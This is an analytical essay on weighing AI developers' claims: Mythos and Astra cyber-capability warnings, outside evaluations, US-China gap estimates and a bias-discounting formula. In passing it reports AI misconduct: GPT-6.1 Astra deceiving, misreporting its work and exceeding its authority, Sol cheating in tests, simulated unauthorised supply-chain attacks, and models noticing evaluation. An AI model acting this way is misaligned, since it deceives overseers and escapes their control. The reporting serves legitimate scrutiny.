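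Anthropic withheld the details of more than 99% of the flaws because nobody had repaired them yet, and Carlini and colleagues admitted that this made some claims hard to verify. For some flaws they published a cryptographic hash, a short code that is calculated from a document and changes if the document does. They promised to release each hashed document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's makers. Outsiders can then use the hash to confirm that Anthropic had the document in April, but they still have to read it to judge whether the flaw is real.

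Critics offered other reasons for holding the model back. Richard Whaling, a researcher at a cybersecurity start-up quoted by Nolan (2026) in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, shared Anthropic's worries about misuse but also thought the company probably lacked the chips to offer such a large model widely. Olson noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, though she conceded that outsiders couldn't tell how far it was exaggerating. Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially filed its first papers for the sale on 1 June, eight weeks after the warning.

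### What the outside test confirmed

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports the first detailed results from outside the company. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks that no model could complete before April 2025. Each task tests a single skill, so the institute also used a simulated attack on a corporate network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and the institute estimates a person would need 20 hours to complete it.

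Mythos was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of its 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. With so few attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Mythos failed to complete a second simulation, which involved industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary office computers, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

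| Anthropic's claim | What the institute's test shows |
|---|---|
| Mythos can carry out attacks without human steering | It can do so against small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them |
| It is much better than earlier models | It was better at long attacks. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps |
| AI can surpass all but the most skilled humans | The institute did not run people and the model against each other |
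| Mythos found thousands of serious flaws in real software | The institute did not check these flaws |
| A general release would need stronger safeguards | The institute could not say whether Mythos could attack well-defended systems |

The simulated networks had no defenders trying to stop the attack, and Mythos was not penalized for setting off alarms. A real company with good security would be a harder target. But the institute also limited how much computing the model could use, and expected it to do better with a higher limit.

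Readers drew different conclusions from the institute's test. Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, thought it supported Anthropic's claim, while UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* called the picture "more nuanced" than the hype. They disagree partly because they emphasise different results. The institute found continued improvement on the single-skill tasks but a much larger advance on long attacks.

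A month later, the institute tested a newer version of Mythos. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that the newer version finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the second simulation in 3 of 10. The rise from three to six on the 32-step attack could be luck, but completing the second simulation was new. An observer who had dismissed the April warning as marketing would have underestimated the model.

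### What the Astra decisions cost OpenAI

OpenAI issued a similar warning about GPT-6 Astra. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest cybersecurity level in its safety policy. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the designation on 1 September. A model is Critical if, without a person guiding it, it can either develop working attacks on unknown flaws in many well-protected systems or, given a general goal, plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target.

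OpenAI's evidence was specific, but the company published it itself. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra also found and exploited two flaws nobody had known about. In separate expert-led tests, it built an attack that let a web page run commands on the visitor's computer.

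The designation had real drawbacks. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and at first limited its advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. Ordinary customers also had to put up with false alarms, which could stop legitimate work, even work unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

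OpenAI also paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and held back one large training run until 28 August. But *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons for this caution: the early evidence about Astra and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents. The attack would probably have forced some pause anyway, so these delays are at most partly evidence that OpenAI believed its warning about Astra.

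A company bluffing about an ordinary model might have accepted a few weeks' delay for the publicity. It would have been less willing to annoy paying customers with false alarms, since they would soon notice that the model was ordinary. OpenAI released Astra within days of the designation, so customers could judge its general ability, but they could not easily check the claim about cyberattacks because the public version restricted such work.

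OpenAI accompanied the warning with reassurance, calling Astra its "most aligned model to date", meaning the one most likely to respect its instructions and limits. In a test with tempting opportunities to cheat, Astra never took them, while GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of runs. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out simulated, unauthorised attacks through a target's software suppliers. The tests were different, so both results may be correct. Still, a listener who accepted the warning should not have accepted the reassurance with it, because saying that a model is dangerous but has been made safe flatters its developer much more than saying only that it is dangerous.

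On 28 September OpenAI made the less flattering announcement that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and exceeded its authority without asking. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that the news came at an awkward time, a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference.

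Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much revenue this cost. The earlier Astra was still available, so OpenAI lost only the extra sales the new version would have brought, and perhaps some customers to rivals. But a company trying to look powerful would have little reason to announce that its new agent lies about its work, because businesses buy agents to follow instructions.

OpenAI might also have held back a poor product and called the problem "safety" because that sounds better than "quality". According to Mint, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off in which the model had become less likely to give up on hard tasks but more likely to overstep its limits. Customers might have disliked that even if it never caused serious harm. In that case, the admission would still be true, but OpenAI would have given up less by shelving the model than it seemed.

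### How a warning can be both sincere and promotional

A company can promote itself without lying by choosing true statements that raise its value, which is the best case for reading these warnings as promotion. Calling a model dangerous also gives the company a respectable reason to withhold the evidence, so it can get the attention a breakthrough would bring with less scrutiny. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos gave some of the world's richest customers up to $100 million in free use, after which they would pay about five times the price of Opus. If Anthropic had too few chips to meet demand, it may have given up little by making everyone else wait.

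The best case for sincerity is that an honest developer with such a model would warn the makers of vulnerable software, give them time to make repairs, restrict access and explain why. These steps would attract as much publicity as a bluff, so the publicity is not evidence of one. Anthropic also gave the British government's testers access to a model it had called exceptional, which would have been risky if the claim were false.

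These readings are compatible, because one is about whether the developer believes its warning and the other is about what it gains by publishing it. Paulo Shakarian, an AI professor quoted by Nolan, praised Project Glasswing both for reducing new risks and for appealing to companies' security chiefs. A warning can therefore be true, sincere and good for sales, so its marketing value is a reason to check it but not to reject it.

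### Checks that help to separate them

A specific warning is easier to test than a general one. The OpenBSD flaw was in a named program and had a stated effect, so the program's maintainers could have denied that it existed, but they repaired it. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing humans within ten years above 10%. He may be sincere and right, but no test of a current model could settle the question, and readers can infer little from his estimate about what Anthropic's products can do.

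Outside confirmation is most useful when the tester has results from other models to compare. The AI Security Institute has used the same kinds of cybersecurity test since 2023, so it could check whether Mythos was an unusual advance. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the institute estimated in February 2026 that AI cybersecurity capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were both well ahead of that trend, so Anthropic was right that something important had changed, but the change was not limited to its own model.

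The revenue a developer gives up is better evidence that its warning is sincere than the money it spends on the announcement. Anthropic's $100 million in credits was worth little more than one day's sales, based on Nolan's figure of $30 billion in annual revenue. The credits also cost Anthropic less than their face value because they were for its own product.

The larger cost to Anthropic of restricting Mythos should have been the lost sales, but this depends on how many chips it had. Suppose Mythos sells for five times as much as Opus and needs five times as many chips to do the same amount of work. Each chip then brings in the same revenue with either model. Anthropic loses no revenue by withholding Mythos if Opus customers are already using every chip, but if some chips are idle, it loses the revenue they could have brought in. An investor could therefore learn more from how busy the company's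 chips were than from the price of Mythos.

Some warnings don't delay a release. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on the same day it announced stricter safeguards for the model, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*.

Company filings provide another check, because American law makes companies liable for misleading investors in them. Anthropic's public filing in October 2026 devoted 93 of its 335 pages to risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* compares this with 38 pages in the filing by SpaceX, which owns xAI. But a company is more likely to face a lawsuit for omitting a risk than for listing an unnecessary one, so a long list is only weak evidence of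 what its managers believe.

Readers can learn more by comparing what a company tells investors with what it says elsewhere. In September Dario Amodei publicly called for slower AI development, and Anthropic released a new Opus model ten days later. Wang and Soni report that Anthropic's draft filing described continuous, overlapping releases as "inherent" to staying at the frontier. These statements are consistent if Amodei meant that all developers should slow down together. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads the public filing that way, but also thinks it plays down the danger and how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety. If it does play down the danger, Anthropic evidently didn't think more alarm would always help it sell shares.

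The draft filing also contains a warning with little promotional value. Anthropic told investors that its models may realise when it is testing them, which seriously limits the company's ability to judge whether they are safe. A customer could look for the same caveat in Anthropic's safety claims when it launches a model.

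## Judging claims about how far behind a rival is

Developers know their own models better than anyone but know much less about a rival's. Yet governments often rely on developers and others to tell them how far China is behind the United States in AI. These sources may have little private information about the gap and still benefit from a particular estimate, so what they say can be wrong because of honest error, motive or both.

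In 2026, estimates of the American lead over China ranged from a few weeks to nine months. Tarun Chhabra and Sasha Baker, who run national security policy at Anthropic and OpenAI, gave their estimates in the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports a British estimate, and Alvin Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, written for the Asia Society, an American institution, gives another. The table also includes Epoch AI and two vaguer remarks, by Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, and Tang Jie, founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu.

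| Speaker and date | Estimated lag | What it compares | Method | Possible interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Chhabra), summer 2026 | 6–9 months | Best Chinese and American models | None given | Competes with Chinese developers and wants strict chip controls |
| OpenAI (Baker), summer 2026 | About 6 months | Best Chinese and American models | "Best guess" | Competes with Chinese developers |
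| Epoch AI, May 2026 | 4 months | Best open-weight and closed models | Index of many tests | No obvious stake, though OpenAI has funded some of its work |
| CAISI, May 2026 | About 8 months | DeepSeek V4 and American models | Tests in five fields | Works to advance American leadership in AI |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2026 | 4–7 months | Open-weight and leading models | Cybersecurity tests only | A serious threat makes its work look more important |
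| Graylin, spring 2026 | 2–3 months | Best Chinese and American models | None given | Wants narrower export controls and has long helped American firms in China |
| Nvidia (Huang), November 2025 | "Nanoseconds" | Not specified | None given | Wants to sell chips to China |
| Zhipu (Tang), January 2026 | May be widening | Chinese and American models | None given | Needs more chips, but also investors |

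### How one gap becomes several

Epoch's figure depends heavily on how it defines catching up. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date when the leading model was not clearly better. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculated the scores many times from random selections of the test results, and counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations.

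This gave an average lag of four months. Requiring the open model to score higher outright would raise it to six. The average score gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The same index can therefore support an estimate of four, six or eight and a half months.

The gap between open and closed models differs from the gap between Chinese and American models, but the two may have been similar in this period. Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, slightly above the 150.2 of Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max. Epoch AI compared all Chinese models with the American frontier since 2023 and found an average lag of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

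The choice of tests can matter even more. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 matched models only two months old. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on one of those tests, so the two estimates can differ this much without anyone fabricating scores.

V4 scored 97% on one mathematics exam, just behind GPT-5.5's 100%. On PortBench, a private test of translating programs into other languages, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI chose its tests before it knew the results and combined the scores on a scale where every 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead, so it should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 has an even chance of solving.

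Epoch AI thinks its estimate of the gap may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and American companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests show. But testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may make the models perform worse and the gap look larger than it is.

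Some estimates give the gap as a percentage, which is easy to mistake for a measure of time. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's figure for June, down from 9% in May. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3% in October. In late November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, the best Chinese model scored 47 on one index and the best American model 65, a gap of 28%. The index had recently changed its tests, and new American models had come out. A percentage gap also shrinks when both countries' models approach the maximum score, even if China is still as many months behind.

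### Kimi K3 and the vanishing lead

The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 produced the most dramatic claims. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) relied partly on votes from Chatbot Arena, where K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and tied with GPT-5.6 Sol. Ryan Fedasiuk, a researcher at the American Enterprise Institute, wrote that the gap had closed to "a matter of weeks", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

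Moonshot's own results were less one-sided. Of the 35 tests counted in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 but Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5 on only 12. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 significantly below the latest leading models at cybersecurity. A model can do well when people compare its answers with another model's and still be months behind at breaking into computers.

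Release dates can also make the lead look smaller than it is. In *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, a forum commenter calculates a gap of less than two months from public releases. The estimate rises to about six months when the commenter includes Claude Mythos, which they say Anthropic already had internally. Chinese developers may also have unreleased models, so counting only the American ones could overstate the lead.

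### Where motive may matter

These differences explain part of the disagreement, so less of it needs to be attributed to motive. Anthropic's estimate of six to nine months is close to CAISI's result and Epoch's long-run average. Graylin's estimate of two to three months is close to what a comparison of release dates or developer-selected tests would give. He may have preferred that figure because he wants narrower controls, but he could have reached it honestly. His estimate deserves less weight mainly because he doesn't explain it.

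It is harder to tell which way CAISI's interests would bias its estimate of the gap. The Trump administration has instructed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and CAISI describes itself as part of the effort to advance American leadership. A large gap would make American companies look good, but a small one would make China seem more threatening and CAISI's work more urgent. CAISI's published method is therefore a better guide to the estimate's reliability than its motives are.

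Huang's "nanoseconds" was a figure of speech, but it suited Nvidia, because a tiny gap makes the export controls look useless. Tang had good reason to sound optimistic just days after Zhipu's shares began trading, yet he said the gap might be widening. That makes his remark more credible than a boast would have been, although Chinese developers who complain about a shortage of chips may also be hoping for government help.

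A speaker's motive matters more when they estimate something nobody can observe. Chhabra said the American lead would be about 18 months if Chinese companies didn't distil American models. On his figures, distillation saves China nine to 12 months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American developers. Following American developers therefore saves China about seven months, but this includes methods other than distillation, such as copying proven techniques. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* quotes an estimate that a gap of three to six months could almost double without distillation.

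Anthropic, whose own models are being distilled and which wants the government to stop the practice, thus attributes the most to distillation. It may also know more than outsiders, because it can see suspicious use of its models. All three figures are guesses about what the gap would be without distillation, and Anthropic's guess needs more support than its estimate of the current gap.

In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that a government thinking of slowing American AI should ask how doing so would change the gap between American and Chinese models. If Chinese developers depend heavily on following American ones, they would slow down too.

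### Who has used the China race

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* documents companies using fear of China to support many different requests. The article argues that the race is overstated, and it draws on a paper its author co-wrote. It also discloses that its main funder supported think tanks that helped shape the export controls.

Some companies that warned about China's AI efforts wanted money. In 2017 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep pace. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most mental tasks.) One official later concluded that the story was a sales pitch. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, which won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022, told a congressional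 subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States.

Others wanted less regulation. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website claiming that SB 1047, a Californian bill requiring safety tests, would "let China take the lead on AI". A group funded by Meta ran advertisements about the race while opposing state AI laws. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission on the Trump administration's AI plan, partly to argue for faster data-centre construction and looser copyright rules.

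Companies have used the AI race to argue for opposite policies on export controls. Anthropic wants to keep advanced chips from China. Nvidia says the United States wins by selling its technology abroad. A trade association that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has also opposed stronger controls.

This is good evidence that companies use the race for their own ends, but it doesn't show that they exaggerated China's capabilities. Altman's story comes closest to a documented case of threat inflation. Wang's spending claim also looks doubtful given later company figures. Chan (2026) told Congress in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned $650 billion in 2026 alone. But Wang was speaking about an earlier period and may have been counting government spending.

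Many of the other arguments don't depend on an inflated estimate. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, said that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead", so "every month counts". Anthropic uses the same range and ChinaTalk uses a similar one, and their disagreement is mostly about what to do with the lead. Anthropic argues for chip controls, while ChinaTalk argues that the United States has room to slow down.

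### Why a narrow gap can justify concern

A speaker who benefits from raising an alarm may still be right about the danger. If China is about six months behind, it should have a model comparable to Claude Mythos within months of Anthropic developing it. Chhabra argues that the same gap becomes more worrying as both countries' models improve, because a model six months behind the best can still cause serious harm.

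Open weights add to the problem, because nobody can recall every copy. In August 2026, according to Minval, Zhipu delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks because of the model's cyber abilities. Developers downloaded it more than 1.4 million times, and within days one of them published a version without its built-in safeguards. Anyone defending a power grid has reason to worry about this whether China is four months behind or eight.

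Concern about China doesn't justify every policy that people defend with it. The danger from GLM-5.3 is a strong reason to repair software quickly but a weak one to loosen copyright rules. Chan thinks the export controls have slowed Chinese AI in the short run but may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the longer run.

### Is this another missile gap?

Several writers have compared fears about Chinese AI with the missile gap. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* made the comparison in November 2024, after the congressional commission proposed its Manhattan Project for AI. Minval describes a more recent comparison that appeared in *Foreign Policy*.

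The comparison with American forecasts about the Soviet Union in the 1950s works best for claims about what China intends. Jacob Helberg, a member of the commission, told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI". Obsolete found no evidence for this in the commission's 793-page report. Helberg also advised the head of Palantir, a company that sells AI to the military. The 1950s forecasters also filled gaps in their evidence with assumptions about what Soviet leaders wanted, and some of them belonged to organisations that gained from high estimates.

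Chan says that Chinese policymakers mainly want to use AI throughout the economy and are not aiming for AGI. But some Chinese companies say they want to build AGI, and China's latest five-year plan mentions exploring ways to develop it.

The comparison fails for models that China has released. American analysts couldn't test a Soviet missile themselves, but CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 on Nvidia chips and chose its own tests. The resulting disagreements are also much smaller. The 1957 forecast of 500 Soviet missiles was 125 times the actual number, while the table's longest estimate in months is about four and a half times its shortest. And the missile gap was a supposed Soviet lead, whereas all the estimates in months put the United States ahead.

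Experts have also underestimated China. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, recalls that in 2022 some put the American lead at three years or more. Obsolete questioned China's intentions, not the quality of its models, but DeepSeek's R1 would have surprised anyone who took the comparison to mean that Chinese AI was far behind. R1 came out two months later. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) drew a more useful lesson from the missile gap, which was to gather more intelligence and assess it soberly.

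That advice matters most for what outsiders can't test, such as secret military models or a hidden government project to build AGI. An AGI project would probably need an enormous concentration of chips, and Transformer reports no concerted move by the Chinese government to centralise its computing power. This is some evidence against such a project, but smuggled chips and data centres rented abroad would make it harder to detect.

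## Putting a number on the discount

Budgets and safety rules often need a figure, so a listener has to turn judgements about motives, costs and outside checks into an estimate. A simple formula for doing this can't make weak evidence strong, but using one requires the listener to write down each assumption, so other people can dispute it.

### Capability, bias and noise

The formula treats the claimed figure as a sum:

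claim = true capability + bias + noise

The true capability is what a fair and very thorough test would find. Bias is error that comes from the speaker's motives and methods, such as using a test setup that favors the model or leaving out bad results. It is positive when the speaker overstates the capability and negative when the speaker understates it. An honest mistake that always pushes the figure the same way also counts as bias. Noise is accidental error that is as likely to raise the figure as to lower it, such as luck on a short test.

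The listener also needs a prior, which is their best estimate before hearing the claim, and a standard deviation for each quantity to show how unsure they are. If the errors follow a bell curve, the truth lies within one standard deviation of the estimate about two-thirds of the time. The variance is the standard deviation squared. If the true capability, bias and noise all follow bell curves and are unrelated to each other, the best estimate is:

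estimate = prior + weight × (claim − expected bias − prior)

weight = prior variance / (prior variance + bias variance + noise variance)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a listener expects a model to score 50 on some test, with a standard deviation of 10, and the developer claims 75. The listener expects the developer to inflate its score by 8, with a standard deviation of 6, and thinks the noise has a standard deviation of 3. Subtracting the expected inflation leaves 67. This adjusted score gets a weight of 100/(100 + 36 + 9), or 0.69, so the listener's new estimate is 50 + 0.69 × 17, or about 62. The variance falls from 100 to 100 × (1 − 0.69), or 31, which gives a standard deviation of about 5.6.

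Suppose the listener can't tell whether the developer wants to look strong or weak. The expected bias is then 0, but its standard deviation might be 15. The weight falls to 100/(100 + 225 + 9), or 0.30, and the estimate falls to about 57.

| What the listener knows about the bias | Expected bias | Standard deviation of bias | Weight on the claim | Estimate | Standard deviation of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
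| Its exact size | 8 | 0 | 0.92 | 66 | 2.9 |
| Its direction and rough size | 8 | 6 | 0.69 | 62 | 5.6 |
| Neither its direction nor its size | 0 | 15 | 0.30 | 57 | 8.4 |

A listener should adjust a claim for bias if the bias is known, and give the claim less weight if it isn't. Medical statisticians use the same rule. *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* (Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2009) reanalysed eight studies of a treatment given to some pregnant women to protect their later babies from a blood disease. Adjusting for each study's likely biases raised the estimated benefit by about 10% and almost tripled its variance. Correcting for bias can therefore make a claim look stronger while leaving the listener less sure of it.

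*Reporting Bias* (Nguyen, 2015) describes a model by the accounting researchers Fischer and Verrecchia that leads to the same formula. A company's manager may want to push the share price up or down, and investors don't know which. The less they know about the motive, the less weight they give the manager's report. On average, managers gain from being able to misreport only if investors are unsure enough about which way managers want to move the price. A speaker may therefore benefit from hiding its motives as well as its capabilities.

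Bertomeu, Cheynel and colleagues fitted a version of this model to American company accounts in *How uncertain is the market about managers' reporting objectives?*. They found that managers inflated earnings very little on average, and that investors had a fairly good idea of managers' motives. Even so, they estimated that the remaining doubt deprived investors of information equal to between half and one standard deviation of the surprise in a company's true earnings. The doubt is probably larger for governments and private AI laboratories, because they disclose much less about their motives than American companies, which must disclose their managers' pay and share dealings.

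The formula can fail in two ways. First, it assumes that bias adds a fixed number of points, but some biases grow with the quantity, as autocracies' exaggeration of their growth appears to. In that case the listener should divide the claim instead of subtracting from it. Second, the formula gives unreasonable estimates for extreme claims. In the first example, the listener expected a claim of about 58, give or take 12. If the developer had claimed 200, the formula would have produced an estimate of about 148. A claim that far from what the listener expected is a sign that one of the assumptions is wrong, and the listener should find out which before calculating anything.

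### Why honest speakers inflate too

Once listeners subtract 8 points from every claim, they will read a developer's honest report of 67 as 59. Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026), in *Truth and Deception*, separate lying from deceiving for this reason. An expected exaggeration doesn't deceive a rational listener, but a literally true statement can mislead one who expects exaggeration.

Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed that company managers who care about their share price will inflate profits even though investors see through it. Many economists had argued that such managers wouldn't bother, because investors wouldn't be fooled.

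In his model, managers can raise this year's profit by giving up a larger amount next year, for example by skimping on customer service. Investors can't see how much managers do this, but they expect it and subtract the usual amount from reported profit. No single manager can change that subtraction, so one who stopped inflating profit would make the company look worse than it was.

Suppose investors discount future income at 10% a year, managers expect to sell a tenth of their shares at today's price, and an extra dollar of profit today raises investors' forecasts for every later year by 50 cents. By Stein's formula, managers will keep boosting this year's profit until the last extra dollar costs $1.83 of next year's profit. If they ignored the share price, they would stop at $1.10. The company wastes money without fooling investors. Stein compares this to a prisoner's dilemma. Both sides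 would be better off if managers didn't inflate profits and investors didn't discount them, but then any manager could gain by inflating.

A developer might similarly move engineers from improving its model to tuning it for a famous test, because everyone assumes its rivals do the same. In Stein's model, the pressure is strongest when investors rely heavily on current profits to predict future ones. By the same logic, developers have the most reason to inflate their scores on the tests that listeners trust most, as we would expect from Goodhart's law.

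In Stein's model, overstatement stops at some point only because each extra dollar of it costs more than the last. Nothing similar limits vague boasts, so the formula suits test scores and production figures better.

Investors seem to correct for bias more readily in good news than in bad. Rogers and Stocken (2002), in *Credibility of Management Forecasts*, found that the stock market's immediate reaction to good-news profit forecasts depended on how biased the forecasts were likely to be, but its reaction to bad-news forecasts did not. Yet some companies did lean towards pessimism. When bias was hard to detect, firms in industries with few competitors gave more pessimistic forecasts than firms in industries with many. People who discount only boasts about AI will make the same mistake when a developer understates its capabilities.

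### Counting one source several times

If five newspapers report the developer's claim of 75, the estimate should stay at 62, because they have only repeated the developer's figure. A listener who treats the reports as five independent measurements will wrongly raise the estimate to about 66 and cut its standard deviation from 5.6 to 2.9.

Having five laboratories each rerun the test with the developer's own questions and harness helps a little. Their random errors will differ and average out, but they will all share the developer's bias. In the example, bias accounts for 36 of the 45 units of error variance, so the correlation between any two laboratories' errors is 0.8. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) gives a limit for such cases, which is that any number of sources together are worth at most one divided by the correlation, or 1.25 independent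 sources here. The five laboratories are worth about 1.2. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, called limits of this kind "remarkably low".

Sources can also rely on the same evidence without quoting each other. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (2021) gives the example of financial consultants who base their recommendations on the same data. Three think tanks may likewise give similar estimates of a rival's AI because they all used one leaderboard. An estimate from a single laboratory that tests the AI on questions it chose itself can be more informative than all three.

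### Discounting twice and disbelieving the truth

A listener may subtract a bias that someone else has already removed. If an analyst cuts the developer's 75 to 67 and an official who reads the analyst's report takes off another 8, the official's estimate is 56 instead of 62. The same thing happens when a listener replaces a developer's score with a lower one from an outside test and then marks that down for marketing. The listener also uses the claim twice if the prior of 50 came from the same announcement, already marked down out of distrust.

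A worse mistake is to reject a claim outright because the speaker had a motive to make it. This gives the claim zero weight in the formula, which would be right only if the bias could be any size. Even the listener who didn't know the direction of the developer's bias gave its claim a weight of 0.30.

Analysts came close to this mistake over Iraq. The Butler Report, a 2004 British review quoted in *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002*, found that when the evidence was ambiguous, assessments of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons tended to infer that banned programmes existed. Iraq's record of using chemical weapons and deceiving inspectors influenced the analysts. The Arms Control Association reports that an American commission similarly found that analysts dismissed evidence that Iraq had no weapons because they presumed it was hiding them.

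Their initial suspicion was reasonable, but they used it to explain away the evidence that came later. Suppose an analyst is 80% sure that a country has hidden weapons, and a search would miss such weapons 40% of the time. If one search finds nothing, the analyst should be 62% sure. If a second, equally good search in different places also finds nothing, the analyst should be 39% sure. But an analyst who says that a clever enough liar would always fool the inspectors has raised the chance of a miss from 40% to 100%, and will still be 80% sure after a hundred empty searches.

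### Keeping a record and scoring it

The size of a speaker's past errors is usually the best guide to its bias. To measure those errors, the listener should record each claim's exact figure, date and conditions, and what evidence would settle it. When better evidence arrives, they can subtract the measured figure from the claimed one.

Suppose six of the developer's earlier claims were too high by 18, 0, 13, 2, 7 and 8 points. The average is 8, which is the expected bias. The variance of these errors is about 45, but 9 of that is noise. That leaves a variance of 36 for the bias, or a standard deviation of 6, as in the first example. With only six claims, the average itself could easily be off by nearly three points, so a careful listener would use a slightly larger standard deviation.

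A record of past claims can mislead if it includes only those that were checked, since people tend to check the suspicious ones. The listener should record claims when they hear them, keep boasts separate from claims of weakness, and start a new record when the speaker's incentives change. *Adjusting trial results for biases in meta‐analysis* combines data on past bias with a close assessment of each new trial. A listener can similarly start from the average past bias and adjust it for what is unusual about the present claim. If the listener cares only about a trend, a constant bias matters much less.

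Listeners should score themselves as well. If they are well calibrated, the truth will fall within one standard deviation of their estimates about two-thirds of the time. If it does nine times out of ten, they are too cautious. For claims that are simply true or false, they can write down a probability and later square the difference between it and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false). Someone who gave 80% to a claim scores 0.04 if it was true and 0.64 if it was false. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

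### The procedure on one page

1. Write down the claim as a number, with its unit, date and definition.
2. Set a prior and its standard deviation, using evidence the speaker doesn't control.
3. List the speaker's audiences and decide which way it is pulled. If that is unclear, set the expected bias to zero and increase its standard deviation.
4. Estimate the bias from similar past claims, then adjust it for what the speaker would lose this time if someone caught it lying.
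5. Estimate the noise from the number of trials or the quality of the count.
6. Trace every supporting report to its origin, and count each origin once.
7. Compare the claim with the prior plus the expected bias. If it is more than about three standard deviations away, recheck the assumptions.
8. Apply the formula once, and report the estimate with its standard deviation.
9. Add any safety margin afterwards, as a separate and visible step.
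10. Record the estimate and what would settle it.

In another invented example, a rival government announces that it has 300,000 advanced AI chips in operation. Export records and satellite photographs had suggested 150,000, with a standard deviation of 40,000. The government is courting foreign partners, which probably pushes it to overstate the number, though it might also want to hide smuggled chips. Its earlier announcements were too high by 80,000 on average, apparently because they included chips it had only ordered. The error varied a lot, so the listener gives the bias a standard deviation of 60,000, and allows 10,000 for mistakes in counting. Four state newspapers and a foreign think tank repeat the figure, but all got it from the announcement.

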